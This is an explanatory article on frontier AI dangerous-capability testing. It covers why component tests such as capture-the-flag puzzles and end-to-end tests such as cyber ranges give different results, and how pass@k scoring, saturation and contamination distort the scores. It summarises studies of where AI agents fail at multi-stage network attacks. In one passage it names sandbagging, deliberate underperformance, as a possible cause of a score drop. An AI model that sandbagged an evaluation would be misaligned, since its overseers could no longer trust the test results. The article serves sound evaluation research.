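# When component tests and end-to-end tests disagree in published frontier model assessments

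## Component tests, end-to-end tests and capability thresholds

Google's AI model Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges that each tested a single skill, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). The model solved none of 13 newer challenges that required a complete attack from start to finish.

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, mainly those involving biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Outside evaluators run similar tests. A component test covers one skill or step that a harmful task requires. An end-to-end test requires the model, or a person using it, to complete a whole multi-stage task. Results are discordant when component and end-to-end tests of the same model support different conclusions about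 a capability. Developers publish their test results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and use them to decide which safeguards the model needs.

### Examples from three fields

In cybersecurity, the usual component test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A typical CTF asks the model to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known vulnerability. End-to-end tests usually run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the attacker has to get through several stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists 15 cyber range scenarios. In one of them, the model must break into a vulnerable web application and then move into the system that manages a company's user accounts, with some distracting material along the way.

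Component tests in biology mostly concern laboratory know-how. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out protocols they had used, plant realistic mistakes in them and describe the failed outcome. The model has to find and correct the mistake. The test has 52 protocols, with three questions on each. A language model cannot do the physical work itself, so an end-to-end test needs people to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a trial in which novices, some with access to a model and some without, carry out a simulated version of the core steps towards a biological weapon. The organisers compare how often each group succeeds.

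For AI research, Google uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. The corresponding end-to-end test would give a model an open research question and require it to carry the project through to a finding. Google's definition of the dangerous capability is even more demanding, since the model must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google did not test Gemini 3 Pro on anything of that scale and instead used RE-Bench as a leading indicator.

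Component tests and end-to-end tests differ in degree. OpenAI admits a puzzle to its professional CTF set only if the solution chains two or more exploitation steps, so even these "single-skill" tests contain a short sequence. A RE-Bench task involves hours of planning, coding and checking, which makes it much closer to a whole job than a multiple-choice question is, but it is still a small part of what a research team does in a year. Google describes the benchmark as a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. Cyber ranges are incomplete too. OpenAI notes that its ranges lack the defenders and monitoring of a hardened target, and have less of the clutter that builds up in a network people actually use.

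The scoring does not separate the two kinds of test either. Google counts a challenge in its older, single-skill set as solved when the model captures the flag. It applies the same rule to the newer set, where the model may have to scout a network, exploit one flaw, map what lies behind it and exploit another. The Frontier Model Forum uses the terms "bottleneck assessment" and "threat simulation assessment" for roughly the same distinction, but acknowledges that the line between them is not always precise. A test counts as a component test if it is small relative to the harmful task that worries the evaluator.

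Developers run both kinds of test partly because they differ in how much time and how many resources they need. The Forum estimated in 2025 that a bottleneck assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. Threat simulations take so many more resources that the Forum doubts developers could run one for every model. In biology and offensive hacking, legal and safety limits also prevent developers from testing the full extent of the danger, so the end-to-end test has to use a harmless stand-in.

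### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has committed, in a published safety framework, to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three fields. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what 2021 tools offered. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure but calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

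These definitions describe what somebody could accomplish with the model, often a whole operation, and contain no test scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Two ideas recur in the comparison. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and the other is a system that carries out an attack from end to end without human intervention. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

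Someone therefore has to judge from the scores whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it has not, or that deeper work is needed, such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming (structured attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour). Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

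If the results fall short, the developer can make an inability claim, a statement that the model is acceptable to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities that a severe scenario needs. The Gemini 3 Pro report applies this rule to AI research. The model's combined RE-Bench score was well below the alert threshold, and Google reasoned that a model that does poorly on this narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole.

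Sometimes a developer can neither rule out that a model has a capability nor prove that it does. Google then designates the model as one for which it "cannot rule out" the critical level and applies mitigations accordingly. OpenAI has done the same. This precautionary designation lets a developer apply a threshold's safeguards without claiming that the model has crossed it. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model at its High level, and during development as well for a model at Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model that was then unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for stronger monitoring and containment during training.

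### Uplift, elicitation and pass@k

Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 16 of 50 complete it with a model's help. The success rate rises from 20% to 32%, an uplift of 12 percentage points. Uplift depends on the baseline. Google uses a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, so novices who already have last year's chatbot would be the wrong control group for either. A score on a question set measures the model's performance without a control group, so an evaluator has to argue separately that a good answer would have changed what the reader managed to do.

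Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Google gives its model a program that prompts it to plan and revise, and lets it run commands and Python scripts and search the web. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, because a refusal could be mistaken for ignorance. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because people outside the company keep finding better methods after release. A failed test can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators failed to elicit it.

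The number of attempts is part of elicitation, and evaluators report it with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model gets three attempts at each of five puzzles, and solves one puzzle every time, two puzzles once each and the other two never. It has solved three of the five puzzles at least once, so its pass@3 is 60%. Only 5 of its 15 attempts succeeded, so its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, is 33%.

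Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about a 93% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in twelve attempts.

The right measure of success depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, but one whose failures set off alarms needs a model that works nearly every time. OpenAI's cyber assessment reports pass@12 for professional CTFs, to measure the model's peak skill, and pass@1 for CVE-Bench, a set of real web-application vulnerabilities, to measure consistency. OpenAI counts a cyber range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and also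 requires only one success.

A zero under such a generous rule is more informative than a zero on a single try, though how much more depends on *k*. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but would almost never fail 200 times in a row.

### The four pairs of results

Here, a model passes a test if it meets the threshold the evaluator has set, which may be lower than the word "pass" suggests. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's indicative threshold was the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve, which was 36.4%, so a model can pass while getting most of the questions wrong. A component result and an end-to-end result can combine in four ways.

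| Component tests | End-to-end test | Relation | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Concordant | The model has the capability, at least under test conditions |
| Fail | Fail | Concordant | The model lacks the capability |
| Pass | Fail | Discordant | The model has the separate skills but cannot yet combine them, or the end-to-end test understates it |
| Fail | Pass | Discordant | The model found a way round the missing skill, or the component test understates it |

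Evaluators usually interpret component and end-to-end tests together by starting from the skills an attack requires. If an attack requires three skills and there is no way around any of them, a model that lacks one cannot complete it. Failing a component test is therefore evidence of inability, and the evaluator can stop there. A model that has all three skills might still fail for a reason that none of the component tests covered, so passing them all leaves open whether it can complete the attack.

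The Frontier Model Forum organises its sequence of assessments around this asymmetry. It treats a model that lacks one or more of the bottleneck skills as sufficiently low risk. Once a model gets past every bottleneck the experts could identify, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to a threat simulation. Google says its multiple-choice biology questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. OpenAI uses nearly the same words about its three cyber benchmarks taken together. One of those is the cyber range, so in OpenAI's view even an end-to-end pass may fall short of the threshold.

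A failed component test rules out the whole task only if the component is necessary, and the experts who decide which skills are necessary may be wrong. The Forum's example is a model that fails to think up novel biological threats but might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker might also pair a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at implementation to get past obstacles that stop each model alone. A model that fails today may also pass the same test with tools released next year.

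End-to-end tests avoid part of this problem because the evaluator does not have to guess which skills are indispensable. The Forum accepts that poor performance in a realistic simulation can show low risk even if the model does well on narrow tasks. But it advises caution about negative results, which may reflect a badly designed experiment or too few participants. A laboratory trial can also overstate risk, because the organisers give novices a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find himself.

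## Why a model can pass the parts and fail the whole

A model may pass component tests and fail an end-to-end test because small errors add up over a long task, or because the whole task needs skills that no component test measures. The testing can also be at fault. The evaluators may have given the model too little time or poor tools, or defined success differently in the two tests. A single failed run usually fits all four explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know where in the task the runs stop and how the results change under different test conditions.

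### Errors that compound

If a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p* independently of the others, and one mistake ends the attempt, then the model finishes with probability *p*^*n*. A cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a 32-step attack chain. By this formula, a model that is 95% reliable on each step would finish the chain about 19% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable would finish about 52% of the time. Finishing 30% of the time would require about 96% reliability per step. On a component test, these differences of one to three points would look like noise.

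Rearranging the same formula gives the longest task that a model can finish at a chosen success rate, *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's reliability on each step. For *s* = 50%, a model can complete about 13 steps at 95% reliability, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%.

A published component score is often a pass@k score, which is usually higher than the *p* in this formula. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in five will nearly always pass it given twelve attempts, but it would complete an attack that chains three such puzzles less than 1% of the time if it had only one attempt at each.

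If a model can notice a failed step and retry it once, 95% reliability per step becomes 99.75%, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. Even with 80% reliability, a model that gets four attempts at each step finishes about 95% of the time. But retries only help if the failure is visible and reversible. A model can rerun an exploit that returned an error message. It may not get another chance after too many wrong passwords have locked an account, and a mistaken belief about a network's layout produces no error message.

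Correlated errors can raise or lower end-to-end success. If some runs go well throughout and others go badly throughout, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs finish without errors. In the extreme case, a model gets all 32 steps right in 95% of runs and none right in the other 5%, so each step and the whole task have the same 95% success rate. Positive correlation therefore raises end-to-end success when step success rates are held fixed. Correlation lowers it when an early mistake makes later ones more likely, but only if the model could have recovered from the early mistake.

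Sinha and colleagues looked for this second kind in a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when answering without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. They then edited the chat history to include wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for newer models.

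Researchers still disagree about whether agents (models that act through tools over many steps) become less reliable as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Toby Ord had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the failure rate is constant. If so, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR found that it was only between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that the failure rate probably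 falls during a task.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the easier ones account for most of the successes at long lengths, so the failure rate appears to fall even when it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the rate changes, but only under assumptions that Zhao acknowledges METR's data cannot verify. For five leading models in one release of those data, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the next release, the result depends on how the human completion times were determined.

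The compounding formula also has a mixed record as a forecast. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four length classes. They used the formula to extrapolate from short tasks to longer ones, and they highlight two models that did worse than predicted. One, Qwen3 30B, solved 22% of the long tasks against a prediction of 33%. They attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, though correlation alone would have raised the success rate. Applying the same formula to all the study's long-task results shows that eight of the ten models beat its prediction, some narrowly.

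The type of work mattered more than the length of the task. Average partial credit on software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly reports that agents that control a body can break down after a few actions, while web agents can handle a similar number.

The reliability of individual steps best predicts success on the whole task when each step is the same inside the task as outside it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives the example of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between pegs. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew, so the researchers could estimate the chance of success from a random sample of moves. The steps of a network attack vary much more. Compounding errors are a good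 explanation for end-to-end failure there if the single-attempt success rates for each step multiply to roughly the observed end-to-end rate and the failures are spread along the chain. If most runs stall at the same point, the problem is something other than compounding.

### Skills that no component test covers

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge gives the model a target and a guarantee that the target has a flaw. In a network, the model has to work out which machines are worth attacking, keep track of the passwords and access it has gained, and notice when a line of attack isn't working. METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs and saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information. An evaluator can check for a missing skill of this kind by giving the model what the skill would have produced and rerunning the task, as two 2026 studies did for cyberattacks.

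Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, built their end-to-end tests from component tests. They started with 239 vulnerable systems that an AI agent had already broken into one at a time, and linked them in threes so that each break-in opened the way to the next. They kept a chain only if an agent with working exploit instructions could complete it. This left 287 chains, each set in four networks of different sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges. The tested models did not get these instructions. Each had one run per range at each level of information, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour.

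At the lowest level, the model received only an entry address and the objective. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four models, completed 15.4% of the attacks at that level and 20.1% when it also had a map of the network. At the third level, the model also received the name of the service on each target, the publicly known vulnerability in that service and any credentials the attack required, and Kimi-K3 completed 55.7%. The other three models also improved a little with the map and a lot with the details about each target.

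Jiang and colleagues kept the logs of most Kimi-K3 runs as a dataset. With the least information, 54% of those runs never took the first machine, compared with 26% with the most. Among the runs that did take it, the share that finished rose from about a third to about three quarters. So Kimi-K3 needed help both finding a way in and deciding where to go next.

At the highest level, Kimi-K3 had a higher success rate at the later stages than at the first. It took the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%, so about 87% of the runs that reached each later stage got past it. If the stages had been independent and each had the first stage's success rate, only 40% of runs would have taken all three machines. The higher rate could be a selection effect, since the runs that get further are more often on ranges that suit the model. The later exploits may also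 be easier or harder than the first. Jiang and colleagues note that they cannot separate the difficulty of later exploits from the difficulty of keeping track of the attack. To do that, they would have to start runs from a standard foothold inside the network.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) splits an attack into two tracks. In the web track, agents have 150 steps to look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the network track, they start from an entry point to a company-like network and have 500 steps to take over further machines. This track has eight networks with 156 internal hosts, most of them decoys. Both tracks have a two-hour limit, and each agent made three runs. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, had the best average scores, 16.1% on the web track and 31.7% on the network track. With hints, these rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

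On the web track, a list of the vulnerable pages helped most agents far more than also being told the type of flaw on each one. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the start page but only 11% of those six away. An agent can therefore be good at writing exploits and still fail because it never reaches the vulnerable page. On the networks, agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. In one case they broke into a company wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords, so they missed the login for a code repository, the next step in the intended route.

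In both studies, much of the failure came from search and choice of route. The comparison is limited because the list of flaws in RangeFactory may also have helped the models recall published exploits, and because every hint makes the task a little more like a component test. Even with the fullest hints, the best models failed on nearly half the RangeFactory attacks and more than half of the AgentCyberRange network track.

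### Too little budget or the wrong tools

The final score is the same whether a model ran out of time or got stuck. The budget is the more likely cause if success is still rising when the run reaches its limit, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that performance on its ranges rises with the computing budget.

RangeFactory contains some evidence both for and against the time limit as an explanation. Kimi-K3 completed 60.8% of the attacks in the smallest networks and 50.2% in the largest, where about 50 machines and services were visible. Its median run in the largest networks lasted 56.7 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, so a longer limit might have recovered part of the difference. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 29.0% to 19.2%, but its median run in the largest networks took only 35 minutes, so most of its runs were not short of time. Better prompting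 might have kept it working for longer, which would make this a different kind of elicitation failure. Neither fall is statistically secure under error bounds as cautious as those Jiang and colleagues use.

A more direct test came from building the ranges. The agent that checked whether each chain worked had exploit instructions for every part, yet in one sample of 200 chains it completed only 89 at the first attempt. Sometimes the parts clashed, as when a network rule blocked a connection that an exploit relied on. But Jiang and colleagues attributed 77 failures to how the agent carried out the attack. When they gave it 100 more turns, it completed 14 of the 77. When they also gave it a diagnosis of the failure and let it retry, it completed 31. The larger gain with a diagnosis again suggests that the agent was weak at recovering from errors.

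Evaluators can test the tool set in the same way, by changing it and running the task again. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), on the network cases that every other agent had failed, and it failed them too. Extra tools can also hinder a model. Khanal and colleagues gave their ten models a notepad for recording observations, and it improved none of their scores on long tasks. These results don't rule out that a better tool set would help.

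### Different rules for counting a pass

Some tests disagree because they are scored differently. Under OpenAI's rule of one success in 16 trials, a model that succeeds in 5% of trials passes a cyber range scenario 56% of the time, and one that succeeds in 10% passes 81% of the time. Jiang and colleagues gave each model a single run, so the same two models would score about 5% and 10% on their ranges. The table shows how much the rule changes the pass rate if runs are independent. Its last column uses the strictest rule, pass^k, which requires all *k* runs to succeed.

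| Success rate per run | At least 1 of 3 succeeds | At least 1 of 16 succeeds | All 3 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 56% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 27% | 81% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 66% | 99.7% | 3% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99.9% | 22% |

A pass@k score and a single-run score are therefore not comparable. If an evaluator scores component tests by a generous rule and the whole task by a strict one, the difference in scoring alone can create or widen a gap between the results. The reverse can hide a gap. Neither problem applies to Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results, because Google scored both sets of challenges by the same rule.

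A reader also can't use the formula for independent attempts to convert a single-run success rate into the rate of success in at least one of several runs. On the AgentCyberRange networks, GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 31.7% of the targets per run, and 43.9% in at least one of three runs. If every target had carried the same 31.7% chance, the second figure would have been about 68%. It is lower probably because the model compromises some targets nearly every time and others almost never, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts. A fair conversion needs the results of every run on every task. Liu and colleagues' label for the average single-run rate, "Pass@3 (Avg.)", can also mislead, because pass@3 usually means the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

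Evaluators also differ in how they score partial success. AgentCyberRange gives credit for each machine the agent takes over, so GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% is not the share of networks it captured. The main RangeFactory score gives credit only when the agent reaches the final objective. Kimi-K3 scores 55.7% on that measure and 64.6% on a second measure in the same study, which credits progress along the chain.

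Evaluators also score refusals differently. Jiang and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, Liu and colleagues left out 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to attack, and OpenAI counts refusals as successes. A model that often refuses could therefore look weak, average or dangerous depending on who tested it.

### How soon each kind of gap would close

When the gap between component and end-to-end scores comes from compounding errors, it can close quickly. If a model improves from 90% to 99% reliability per step, its chance of completing 32 independent steps rises from 3% to 72%. Someone watching only the component score would see a good result get slightly better. A model that can detect and retry its failed steps would reach the higher completion rate sooner, because it needs much less reliability on each attempt.

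Component scores cannot show when a model will gain a missing skill, because they do not measure it. A new way of training may add the skill abruptly. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn when it answered directly, whereas R1, the version trained to reason first, could carry out more than 100. An attacker may also supply the skill. Someone who has already scouted a network and identified its flaws can give the model roughly the help that RangeFactory's third level gave Kimi-K3, and for that attacker much of the gap between component and end-to-end performance has already closed.

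If the budget or the tools caused the gap, someone can close it without a new model by allowing a larger budget per run or building better tools. That could happen soon after release, and the developer might not hear of it. Extra turns recovered 14 of the 77 attacks, which suggests that more time alone would sometimes close only a small part of the gap.

A gap created by scoring can disappear when an evaluator rescores the existing logs under one rule, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. A developer comparing scores across two system cards therefore needs to check the scoring rules before treating a change as progress.

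## What a saturated component test can still show

A component score can also stay flat while models improve, because once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a stronger successor has almost no room to score higher. This is the ceiling effect, and a test in that state is saturated. Saturation matters when a model does well on a component test but fails the end-to-end test, because the high component score is often close to the maximum.

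### How a test reaches its ceiling

A simple formula from test theory shows how this happens. A model with ability *a* succeeds on a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). Suppose one model's ability is 4 units above the difficulty of an old test and another's is 8 units above it. They succeed on 98.2% and 99.97% of its tasks, so on a 40-task test their expected scores are 39.3 and 40.0, and one unlucky run would hide the difference. On a test that is 6 units harder, they would succeed on 12% and 88% of the tasks.

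A perfect score on a small test also does not rule out failures. A model that fails 8% of puzzles of a certain kind would solve 35 in a row about one time in 20.

A test saturates sooner when a task counts as solved after one success in many attempts. Anthropic used 30 attempts for the CTFs in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which included 37 of the 40 in Cybench, a public set from four hacking competitions. Opus 4.6 solved all 37 at least once in 30 attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 93%, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cybench still separated the three models by single-attempt success rate.

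Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" is stronger than the scores justify. With 30 attempts per challenge, the model solved all 24 of the web, reverse-engineering and network challenges, but it failed to solve 2 of 18 cryptography challenges and 2 of 7 that involved taking control of software on a remote server. It also scored only 66% on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a short description. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing benchmarks, but CyberGym still showed progress two months later, when Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6.

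Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, solving all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran in April on all ten attempts. Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. Anthropic had also found grading errors that marked correct answers as wrong. The revised chart gives Opus 4.6 100% and Opus 4.5 89%, according to hugobowne's summary, *Section 3: Cyber*. Part of the change from February may come from the slightly different selection of challenges, but a ten-point revision to Opus 4.5's score is still large compared with the differences between recent models. As scores approach 100%, faults in the test can account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

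### Mastered, easy or memorised

A near-perfect score can mean that the model has mastered the skill, that the test was easy, or that the answers were in the training data (contamination). An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by giving the model new tasks, some as hard as the old ones and some harder.

| Explanation of the high score | New tasks of equal difficulty | Harder tasks of the same kind |
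|---|---|---|
| The model has mastered the skill | Score stays high | Score stays high |
| The test was easy | Score stays high | Score falls |
| The answers were in the training data | Score falls | Score falls |

Cybench is exposed to contamination because its challenges are public. Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, shows Cybench scores rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025 in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Some older models' scores in that series are lower than first published, after a correction for contamination.

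Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Irregular also has private tasks, written by specialists and kept out of public challenge sets. Each tests a basic skill, such as analysing a cryptographic scheme or a network protocol. Success on the hardest of these stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. The figures average the best models available at each date, and the tools around the models also changed, so the rise can't be credited to the models alone. It still indicates that models became much better at hard, unfamiliar puzzles over the same period.

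Contamination is also a matter of degree. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that a model exploiting a published vulnerability may still have to build the software, reach the faulty code and adapt an exploit to the target system. Success then reflects both recall and skill, and the score does not show how much each contributed. Such a test cannot measure whether the model would have found the flaw before anyone disclosed it, but this matters less for some threats than for others because many attackers use known flaws.

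For safety decisions, contamination matters mainly when a score is high. Leaked answers can raise a score but would not normally lower it, so a low score on a contaminated test is still evidence that the model lacks the skill. A developer who dismisses a high score as memorisation should have to show that the model does worse on tasks it has not seen.

### What a high score does to an inability claim

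A score at the ceiling of a component test can't support a claim that the model is incapable, as a low score can, but it is also little evidence that the model can carry out the whole harmful task. Suppose 98% of models with the full dangerous capability would pass the test, but only 20% of models without it would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by about five. If models improve until 95% of those without the full capability also pass, the multiplier falls to 1.03, and the same score on the same test is almost no evidence of the full capability.

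Anthropic had used its challenges on attacking remote software partly to rule out danger, because a model without those skills is unlikely to run operations alone or give experts meaningful help. Once Opus 4.6 had solved five of the seven, most of that argument no longer applied. But Anthropic also thought that real operations probably require consistent success on such challenges, and one success in 30 attempts doesn't show consistency. The result therefore neither clearly ruled out dangerous capability nor established it.

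Anthropic faced the same difficulty outside cybersecurity. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. That reading is fair, but an inconclusive result does not support a claim that the model lacks the capability.

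Irregular lists four remaining uses for saturated tests: confirming that a model has reached a given level, detecting regressions, comparing smaller models and measuring specific skills. Confirming a minimum level is valuable because component tests take few resources to run. If a new model fails puzzles that its predecessors solved, the evaluator can investigate the failure before running an end-to-end test.

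A sudden drop in score may have a cause other than lost ability. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than related models on a set of biology questions, and OpenAI traced the dip to the model declining to answer, or answering only in part for safety reasons. It did so on 30% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A drop could also come from a broken tool or from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. These problems are easier to notice on a test the model should pass than on one where nobody knows what score to expect.

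David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that his company had found public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. Armadin has an interest in that view because it sells AI-driven attack testing, and its agents had extra training and human expertise behind them. Slater has a point about the strongest systems, but a Cybench score can still show whether a small model that someone can run on their own hardware is able to write an exploit. He also wants tests to record how much effort or money an attack takes, which could distinguish two models that both finish every task.

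### When the CTF score stayed flat

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional CTFs. On OpenAI's cyber range, the newer model passed 80% of the scenarios and the older one 53%. The CTF score alone would not have shown this difference.

The tie may reflect a lack of improvement in the skill that CTFs measure, rather than the ceiling effect. OpenAI read it this way, as suggesting "no material change in peak CTF performance". Irregular's tests of the same models, which OpenAI published with its own, are consistent with this. On vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 75%, so the newer model showed no gain even though both had room to improve. On simulated network attacks, the newer model led by 86% to 68%. The comparison is loose, however. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than both on network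 attacks, at 100%, but Irregular ran it through a different agent program.

One of the range scenarios tested a step that a CTF would leave out. The model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and then attack the server. A CTF would have told the model to analyse the program. OpenAI found that earlier models completed the scenario only when given the memory addresses the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex completed it without them.

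The jump on the range also rests on few scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five that its predecessor had failed and failed one that its predecessor had passed. If each of the six changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The pass rates alone therefore don't prove a large improvement, and much of the evidence for one comes from how the model solved the scenarios it newly passed.

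Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are a clearer case of a saturated test hiding a difference. Both score 100% on the corrected Cybench. Anthropic then gave them crashes from Firefox 147 and asked them to build exploits that could read and copy a secret, with some of the browser's normal defences removed. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could use four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Many CTFs also test exploit writing, so Cybench's puzzles were too easy to show the gain.

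Saturation can also confuse comparisons between developers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives saturation as one reason why Mythos Preview at first looked no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, despite being much better at developing exploits. The other reason was that some evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

### Harder components, longer scenarios and real systems

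Developers first responded by dropping the easiest tasks. OpenAI removed trivial challenges from its CTF set in July 2025. It once reported results at high-school, collegiate and professional levels, but by GPT-5.3-Codex it reported only the professional level. OpenAI attributed this to "the rise in capabilities" and its investment in more rigorous benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, which has let it keep a longer record. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed about half the apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with less than a year's experience, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 99% on the practitioner tier, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Scores still differed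 on the expert tier: GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error.

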